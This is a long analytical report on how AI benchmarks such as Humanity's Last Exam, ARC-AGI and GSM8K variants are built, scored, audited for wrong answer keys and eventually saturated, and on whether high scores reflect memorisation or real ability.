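On the first version of the exam, GPT-4o scored 3.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.3% and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, 9.1%. On the revised version, o1 scored 8.0%. The filter partly explains these low scores, since it removed questions that models could answer. The scores were still above zero, unlike BERT's on the first round of Adversarial NLI, because a model's answers vary between attempts and it sometimes gets a question right after missing it in the screening. Phan and colleagues left such questions in and warned that small changes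 near zero mean little.

The models were also badly overconfident. Phan and colleagues asked each model to give a confidence level with each answer. A well-calibrated model is right on half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 80 percentage points for every model tested.

### Scores with and without tools

Many later scores come from models that could use tools, usually web search and software for running code. Scale AI's official leaderboard leaves these results out, which is one reason the video-call company Zoom started its own, the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Search lets a model look up obscure facts, but it could also lead the model to the exam's questions and answers, which are public.

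| Date | Model | Tools | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | No | 9.1% (first version) | Phan and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | No | 55.5% (text-only questions) | Artificial Analysis |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | Yes | 44.4% | There's An AI For That |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | 74.2% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not stated | 44.4% | There's An AI For That |
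| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | 46.9% | There's An AI For That |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Not stated | 54.0% | There's An AI For That |
| By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated | 64.7% | LLM Stats |

Anthropic reported the 74.2% in its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Artificial Analysis measured the 55.5% in independent tests (*Humanity's Last Exam*). The difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much scores on the exam rose between August and November, because the model, the tools and the set of questions all changed.

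The scores with unstated conditions come from two websites that collect developers' results, and they probably mix the two kinds of test. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Meta's Muse Spark 42.8%, while LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives it 58.4%. The gap of almost 16 points suggests that the higher score involved tools, a more expensive way of running the model, or both. Grading also affects scores, though less. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that scores rose slightly in August after it improved the grading of several tests, including this one.

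### A forecast of 50% by the end of 2025

In the original paper, Phan and colleagues pointed out that models' scores on other benchmarks had risen from near zero to near perfect in a short time. They thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025.

The forecast was close. Grok 4 Heavy reached 44.4% less than six months after the exam's release, the highest 2025 score among the leading entries on There's An AI For That's list. xAI, the model's developer, also announced a score just above 50% on the text-only questions. By April 2026, LLM Stats ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first on the full exam, at 53.1%, so the forecast was at most a few months early if tools are allowed. Without tools, the first score above 50% in the table is from August 2026, although an earlier model may have passed that mark.

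Phan and colleagues did not forecast when models would reach 90% or any other level that might count as solving the exam. They cautioned that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but not the ability to do independent research.

### Why the filter collects wrong answers

When a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Step 2 therefore keeps nearly every question with a wrong official answer, along with the sound questions that are hard.

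Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 30 of them (3%) have a wrong official answer. The models miss all 30, along with 15% of the 970 sound questions, or about 146. The filter keeps these 176 questions, of which 30 (17%) have wrong answers, almost six times the original share.

In general, if a share *w* of submissions have wrong answers, and models miss a share *m* of those and a share *h* of the sound ones, then

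share of wrong answers after filtering = *wm* ÷ [*wm* + (1 − *w*)*h*].

The share of surviving questions with wrong answer keys grows as models improve, because the models miss fewer of the sound questions. If the models in the example had missed only 5% of the sound questions, 38% of the surviving questions would have had wrong answer keys. A set built the same way today, with stronger models filtering the questions, would need much more careful checking than one built in 2024.

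About 18% of the questions survive in the example, close to the rate for Humanity's Last Exam, where about 19% of the logged attempts got through (13,000 out of 70,000). With that pass rate, an error rate of only 3% among the submissions would make about 16% of the surviving questions wrong.

Reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but many solutions were too specialised to check quickly, and Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. The prizes added to the problem because they rewarded questions that models got "wrong", and models can be marked wrong because the question writer's answer is mistaken as easily as because the question is hard.

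Guo measured the result of a similar process in image recognition. In ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that image classifiers had trouble with, about 40% of the labels were wrong. The wrong labels accounted for 42% to 48% of the apparent errors made by the five most accurate models.

### Disputed answers in chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, carried out the best-known audit of Humanity's Last Exam. It checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions using AI literature searches and human review. Published evidence directly contradicted the official answer for about 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

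One of the disputed questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that lasts for less than a thousandth of a second. Researchers have made only a few atoms of it, and theory predicts that it would be a solid at room temperature. A model that answered radon, the rarest naturally occurring noble gas, would be marked wrong.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks in a later version of their paper. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the whole exam and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. When the team counted an answer as disputed if even one expert objected, the 18% rose to 25%, just outside FutureHouse's margin of error. So most of the difference between the two audits seems to come from how many experts have to object.

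Either way, experts object to a large share of the answers. Some objections may be mistaken, because the questions are at the edge of what specialists know. But even the makers' lower figure of 15.4% is far above the 3.7% of HellaSwag answers that Claude found to be wrong.

### Repaired questions and HLE-Diamond

*HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed the exam's 2,500 questions, verified 668 as correct and revised another 1,143. The other 689 were neither verified nor repaired. For each revision, two experts repaired the question independently, models helped check the repairs for consistency, and another expert made the final decision.

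Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If their scores on the other questions stayed the same, the faulty ones made up roughly 18% to 33% of the total. Models helped with the revision, which may have pushed some of the revised answers towards what models tend to say. But the gains still support the view that the original exam understated what models could do.

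The makers have since cleaned the original questions with input from research communities and published their own refined version, HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis, it has 500 questions that test reasoning and 500 that test knowledge, and 272 of the 1,000 include an image. Artificial Analysis tests models on it without tools and uses another AI model to compare each reply with the official answer. Models that can't process images must answer the image questions from the text alone.

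Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, so the margin of error is about three points either way. The earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 54.9% in Artificial Analysis' older test, but that test used 2,158 text-only questions from the original exam. The 13-point difference probably comes partly from the new model and partly from the new questions, and no published result separates the two effects.

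### Deciding when the exam is solved

Nobody has measured a human baseline for the whole exam, and no single person could be an expert in all its subjects. Researchers could add up the results of specialists answering questions in their own fields, but the total, like the best-rater figure for BIG-Bench Hard, would be a group score that no individual could match. The people who wrote the questions can't provide the baseline, because their answers are the answer key.

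The common threshold of 90% may be out of reach. If all the answers that experts disputed in the makers' review are wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%. If half of them are wrong and the other half are ambiguous questions with even odds of matching the key, the ceiling is

1 − 0.077 − 0.077 × 0.5 ≈ 88%.

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% is 10 to 14 points below that range. If a third of the official answers were wrong, the high end of the estimate from *HLE-Verified*, a model that answered every question correctly would score 67%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, so either fewer than a third are wrong, or the model gave some of the wrong official answers, which it could have found online or seen in training.

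The loss-of-separation rule still works if someone tests several models in the same way. In the August 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 5 by 0.6 points, well within the gap of about three points that chance could explain on a test of that size. But both models scored around 55%, too far below any plausible ceiling for the exam to count as saturated under Akhtar and colleagues' rule.

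Humanity's Last Exam is therefore a censored case, having lasted at least 1 year 9 months by November 2026 under the 90% rule and either estimate of the ceiling. Its full lifetime may never be known, because testers have begun to replace it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its main index because models had saturated it. It then adopted HLE-Diamond for the next version of the index and now lists the original exam as a legacy test. If the cleaning removed most of the wrong answers, 90% will be a fairer threshold for HLE-Diamond than it was for the original.

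## Visual puzzles easy for people and hard for AI (ARC-AGI)

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in November 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows usually two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. In one easy puzzle, for example, the rule is that all the coloured blocks fall to the bottom.

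Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He suspected that AI did well on other tests by using patterns that appeared many times in its training data, and that it would fail on small problems unlike anything in that data. Each ARC-AGI puzzle therefore has its own rule, and solving one takes only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

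The makers designed ARC-AGI around this suspected weakness and did not choose the puzzles based on one model's errors. Newer models therefore could not gain points just by differing from a model used to pick the questions, as they may have done on SWAG and Adversarial NLI.

### Five years of low scores

The winning program in the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, scored 20% on 100 hidden puzzles. It searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations for one that fitted the examples. Language models did worse. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). The best score by any system was still only about 34% in early 2024.

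That year the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, ran a contest with over $1 million in prizes. The winners scored 53.5% using test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on a puzzle's examples before answering.

In December 2024, shortly after the contest ended, OpenAI let the foundation test a preview of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet and colleagues give rough cost estimates of $200 per puzzle for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher one. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted an initial figure of $6,677 for running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each.

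o3 had passed the 85% required for the contest's grand prize, though at a cost far beyond the contest's limits. It was still behind the best-known human result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the contest's hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Between them they solved every puzzle, so wrong answer keys cannot have held models back much, though they may have done so on Humanity's Last Exam.

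OpenAI never released the preview model. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle in a June 2025 table from ARC Prize.

### What ended the first version

Making models larger was not enough to solve ARC-AGI-1. In the June 2025 table, the models without reasoning training, including large recent ones such as Grok 3, scored between 0% and 5.5%. Reasoning training made a big difference but did not guarantee a good score. The first version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got only 15.8%.

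Despite the headline cost, most of o3's improvement over GPT-4o does not seem to have depended on a large computing budget for answering. Using 172 times as much computing raised the preview's score by 12 points, or about five points for each tenfold increase, and took it past 85%. The released o3, at fifty cents a puzzle, was already far ahead of the models without reasoning.

The effect of practice is harder to measure. OpenAI had trained the preview on ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. OpenAI staff denied fine-tuning a special version for the test, but the puzzles could have been part of o3's general training. Contest teams also trained on these puzzles, so using them was not cheating, but it makes the comparison with GPT-4o harder to interpret.

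Very small models can get far by practicing on puzzles. ARC Prize gave its 2025 paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million parameters that scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another prizewinner scored 20–34% with no pretraining or outside data. Neither is a general-purpose reasoner, so a good part of ARC-AGI-1 must have been solvable by narrower methods.

Reasoning training was therefore probably necessary for a language model to solve the set, and more computing power added the last points. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the practice puzzles contributed, because measuring that would require comparing the model with the same model trained without them.

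### Puzzles with several rules at once

Chollet and colleagues had started work on a second version in late 2021, three years before o3. They were mainly worried then about brute-force search. The entries to the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by that method, so almost half the set could be solved without much abstract reasoning. Over the years, teams had also received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles, and could have used those scores to tune their programs to the puzzles.

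ARC-AGI-2, released on 24 March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in each puzzle. In one, the shapes have different numbers of holes, and a key in the same grid shows which colour goes with each number. The solver has to recognise the key, count the holes and recolour the shapes. In other puzzles, each step depends on the result of the previous one.

These changes lowered the scores of every earlier approach. Scores fell from 17% on ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for the 2020 search program, from 56% to 2.5% for the 2024 contest winner, and from 53% to 3.0% for the released o3 at its medium setting. Chollet had expected a smaller drop: in December 2024, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*, he thought the new version might hold o3 below 30%, while a smart person would score over 95%.

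The foundation tested the new puzzles on 407 members of the public, and at least two of them solved each puzzle it kept. It therefore says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but this describes the group, and individuals solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. The foundation's website gives an average of 60%, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average was 53% or lower on the hidden puzzles used to test commercial models. These three figures may understate what people can do, because the testers counted any puzzle that someone looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so anyone who skipped a puzzle to earn the $5 reward on an easier one would have lowered the average.

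| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | Not given | Chollet and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 | *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | 75% (public puzzles) | Under $8 | The Decoder |
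| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | Not given | There's An AI For That |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | Not given | There's An AI For That |
| December 2026 | Winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% | Not given | Faisal |

ARC-AGI-2 lasted about nine months before a model reached the average tester's score. It took 13 months for a model to reach 85%, according to dates from There's An AI For That. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 83.3% seven weeks earlier was statistically just as good, because the hidden set has only 120 puzzles and the margin of error is about six points.

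Contest entries took longer because they had to run offline on modest hardware. No one won the ARC Prize grand prize in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% the following year, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open model on four graphics cards for twelve hours. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step checked and revised their answers. Frieder credits the result to many small design and training choices, none of them decisive alone.

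The argument about practice came up again with this version. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) paper describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct reasoning, millions of times over. The hidden puzzles would then be familiar to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with both versions, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, the standard ARC-AGI colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor any colours.

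That is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC-AGI material, but weak evidence that it had practised heavily on such puzzles. The colour code appears in public papers and software about the test, so a model could learn it from ordinary web text.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, announced on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and a few possible actions but isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to work out what the actions do and how to win. The foundation also changed how it guards against practice by publishing only 25 games, keeping 110 hidden, and making the hidden ones harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

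The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. If people need 20 actions and a model needs 40, it scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more, and the testers stop a model that has used five times the human number.

Percentages on ARC-AGI-3 therefore mean something different from those on the earlier versions, and a small improvement in play can raise the score a lot. A model that finishes every level of every game but always takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25% overall. To reach 85%, it can use at most about 8% more actions than people.

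The human baseline is also demanding. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number is even. It excludes people who got stuck, so a typical person would score below 100%.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% later in the spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports that the best verified score by July was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol.

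### Letting the model keep its reasoning

Much of the remaining gap came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. The official harness carried a model's written replies from one turn to the next but discarded its private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its earlier replies at every move.

OpenAI objected to this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). One setting kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other condensed the history when it grew too long. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

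The foundation kept its harness plain because a score achieved with a specialized harness partly reflects the work of the people who wrote the software. In an earlier trial, researchers built a harness with three public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues' harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them, reached about 99%, but on the easier public games. Similarly, NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system.

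OpenAI's objection is stronger than a request for custom software would be, because developers use its two settings for ordinary work and neither contains advice about games. ARC Prize now publishes results both ways. Its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, lists scores of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

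| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not given |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

The December scores come from Faisal's report. Astra's September runs cost about $26,000 on the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter, or roughly $475 and $340 for each of the 55 games. More reasoning made the standard runs cheaper. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% and the runs cost $48,000, because it needed more moves to finish a game.

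The harness had a larger effect than the choice between leading models, much as chain-of-thought prompting did on BIG-Bench Hard. But here the change of set-up alone can't explain Astra's score. Tripling GPT-5.6's score would still have left it far below Astra's, so the models must also have improved a great deal between July and September.

### Three versions compared

The 85% mark allows a rough comparison, although it is a stricter requirement on ARC-AGI-3.

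| Stopping rule | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% by any model at any cost | 5 years 1 month | 1 year 1 month | 5 months with the adapter, at least 8 months on the standard harness |
| 85% in the offline contest | At least 5 years | 1 year 8 months | At least 8 months |

ARC-AGI-1 is censored under the contest rule because the contest moved to the second version before anyone won. The ARC-AGI-3 contest is still open, with a best final score of 72.56% in 2026.

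Lifetimes in the first row appear to collapse partly because most of the first version's five years passed before reasoning models existed. ARC Prize published results for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024, and o3 passed 85% three months later. When the second and third versions came out, developers already had the method that had beaten the first and were improving it quickly. Neither version had a period like the four years in which language models went from 0% to 5% on the first.

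The versions also test different things. ARC-AGI-2 removed much of what search programs could solve and added kinds of rules that current models handled badly. ARC-AGI-3 added exploration, unknown goals and a count of moves. Both versions brought scores back to near zero because they were designed around the known weaknesses of the previous winners. BIG-Bench Extra Hard took the same approach when it replaced all 23 tasks. The shrinking lifetimes therefore show how long three successive ideas about AI's weaknesses stayed correct. A fair repeat of the first test would have been a fresh batch of single-rule puzzles, and o3's successors would probably have solved most of them on the day of release.

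The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It again targets an ability that the current winners are thought to lack, this time inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

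## Whether the weakness disappears when the test set is solved

BERT almost matched people on SWAG in October 2018 but scored only 47% on HellaSwag seven months later. It had solved SWAG without getting much better at predicting what happens next.

A model may score high on a test set because it has memorised the questions, which are often on the public web. It may also have had narrow training, which teaches the format of one set or the habits of its writers. The model has overcome the weakness that the set recorded only if it has improved at the underlying task, in which case it should also do well on questions that nobody prepared it for.

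The remaining errors are just as hard to interpret. If a model scores 95% on an old set, its errors on the other 5% could come from wrong answer keys, occasional slips or what is left of the original weakness. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by correcting old tests, writing new questions and collecting new failures from improved models.

### Corrected versions of old tests

Vendrow and colleagues turned their relabelled samples from fifteen older tests into "platinum" versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. The tests included Winograd schemas, three BIG-Bench Hard tasks and GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

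For most of the tests, the team gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked information or had several reasonable answers. One GSM8K problem, for example, began with ten stalls of cows and ended with twenty. The team removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions they examined.

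This procedure misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key. But the team checked all the remaining errors by hand, so those are real. The table gives the average number of errors per model before and after the corrections.

| Test | Task | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading comprehension | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
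| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd schemas | Pronouns | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Faulty questions caused more than half the apparent errors on eight of the fourteen text-only tests. The Winograd schemas were an exception. A fine-tuned model had scored above 90% on them in 2019, yet in early 2025 the average model still missed 15 of the 195 clean questions. In one question, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, misidentified what "it" referred to.

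Vendrow and colleagues tested whether some of the misses were more than slips by generating similar questions. They found real weaknesses, but each was limited to particular models. One missed question asked which of two events happened second. On new questions of this form, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time, while other models had no trouble. In another miss, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then "rounded up" to 738. It made the same mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

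Stronger models made fewer errors overall. On the 2,752 clean questions in the fourteen text-only tests, GPT-4o's August 2024 version made 65 errors and o1, at its high setting, made 13, none of them on the three BIG-Bench Hard tasks. But the newer, smaller o3-mini made 62 errors, 35 of them on SQuAD2.0.

Corrected tests give stronger evidence that a model has a weakness than that it doesn't. Missing a clean, easy question is a failure even if the question was in the model's training data, but a correct answer may come from memorisation, since most of these questions had been public for years, or from training on many similar questions. No scores for the leading models of late 2025 or 2026 appear to be public, so these results are mainly evidence about an earlier generation of models.

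### New problems to match old ones

Scores on GSM8K, which was not a failure set, followed a similar path, from about 34% at release to about 97%. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for memorised questions using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from a language model.

A lower score on new problems means little if the problems are harder, so the team that built GSM1k matched its problems to GSM8K's in number of solution steps and size of answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two models too old to have seen GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

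Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of the questions. But this relationship explained only about a third of the variation between models, so other causes probably contributed.

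Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost about 6% but still got more than half of GSM1k right. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubted that its developer had kept GSM8K out of only that model's training data. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has seen the test.

The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, expecting school mathematics to be too easy by then for comparing new models. Nobody appears to have reported GSM1k scores for the leading models of 2026.

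### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

An easier way to get new questions is to alter old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the altered problems, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

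Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.0%, and one small model's by more than 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not reason logically.

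Two studies from 2026 undermine much of this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the changed-number test on 20 of the original open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. If a problem is hard for a model, the model will tend to miss many of its fifty versions, so those versions are not independent tests. When the researchers allowed for this, only eight models showed a significant change. Half of those cases were explained by the altered problems containing larger numbers than the originals.

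A few of the drops persisted. Phi-2 still did significantly worse on the altered problems with two reworded prompts, and its score had also dropped on GSM1k. The evidence therefore supports the suspicion of memorised patterns for some small models, but not for language models in general.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on math problems containing irrelevant clauses. Apple had never released the GSM-NoOp questions by Mirzadeh and colleagues, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. When all 945 were counted, the models' scores dropped about as much as in 2024.

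GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One that passed was about a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. In one that failed, three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 remaining questions, scores fell by two points at most, which chance could explain.

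The GPT-4o tested was the version available when the original paper came out, and its drop disappeared too, so this doesn't show that models improved after 2024. Ambiguous clauses may therefore have caused most of GPT-4o's original failure, in which case there was little weakness to repair.

Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, however. Few people would leave small kiwis out of a count of kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight worked examples in which the right solution ignored an irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse, although the examples made clear what to do with such clauses. The strict audit may also have removed the clauses most likely to mislead a model. With only 117 questions left, a real drop of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

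New questions directly check for memorised answers, because a model can't have seen them. They are a weaker check for narrow training, since a model that has practised on thousands of school problems will also do well on new ones in the same style. Rewording questions can expose some of this dependence on a familiar style, as WinoWhat did for older open models.

### Twenty rounds of new failures

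The most demanding check is to train a model on its failures and then have people look for more. Adversarial NLI did this for three rounds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran twenty rounds, which was practical because it used only ten passages.

Crowd workers wrote statements about the passages and marked whether each one definitely followed. The team ran three versions of the experiment in parallel:

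- **No model:** workers simply wrote statements.
- **Fixed model:** workers earned a bonus for fooling a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- **Updated model:** workers earned the same bonus, but the team retrained RoBERTa after every round on all the statements collected so far.

Each version produced 550 statements per round, and other workers checked the labels. Workers fooled the fixed model about equally often throughout but fooled the updated model less and less often, so its failures on these passages became harder to find.

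For an independent test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same passages without trying to fool any model. The team dropped 21 because too many people disagreed with their labels. Individual people scored 93.2% on the rest.

In the first four rounds, the ordinary statements were the best training data. By round twenty, the model trained on the updated-model statements was ahead, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The benefit extended beyond RoBERTa to ALBERT, which rose from 69.1% to 85.8% after training on the same updated-model statements.

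Twenty rounds repaired much of the weakness on ten passages, but these gains did not carry over to other material. Wallace and colleagues also tested the trained models on two existing inference sets, one of which, HANS, checks whether a model relies on overlapping words. All of the models did about as well as the RoBERTa model they had started from.

That is a warning about narrow training, but it has limited relevance to current AI. RoBERTa was a small model that learned from about 700 statements per passage. The starting version had also already been trained on ordinary data from the other outside set, so it had less to gain there. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on a frontier model.

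### Slips or a lasting weakness

The remaining errors may reflect a weakness that high scores have obscured. If so, a model that misses one question should often miss similar ones, and should miss the same question again if asked it a second time. The errors may instead be rare slips, which should be scattered across questions and become rarer as models improve.

The newest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with a starting question and three close variants. The exam is also a failure set, because the team kept a question only if at least one model from a mid-2026 panel had missed it in four tries.

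Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right when each of its questions comes up four times, or 16 correct answers in a row. For one question with *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the correct answers. The family's score is the product of this figure for its four questions. A single wrong answer among the family's 24 lowers its score from 100% to 33%, because C(5, 4) is 5 and C(6, 4) is 15.

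If a model were equally likely to err on every attempt at every question, its chance of 16 correct answers would be its ordinary accuracy raised to the 16th power. The last column gives that figure.

| Model | Correct on one try | 16 correct in a row | Expected if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% | 38% |
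| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |

All five models did much better than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the questions, so the errors were concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time and answered the rest correctly almost every time, so those failures were not random slips.

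But the errors don't look like a missing skill either. Among the twelve best models, most families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions, and the models got the other three right on all six attempts. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models missed the same question, while the other three caused few errors. Some detail of that question must have been hard for AI in general. A mistake in the answer key could have the same effect, but people had checked this family, and an audit found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong across the exam might be correct.

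Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge sort the wrong answers by cause. About 73% were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misreading a direction. In 8%, the model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. This resembles the habit that Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected in 2024. The habit has not disappeared, but it affected less than 1% of all answers, on questions chosen because models failed them.

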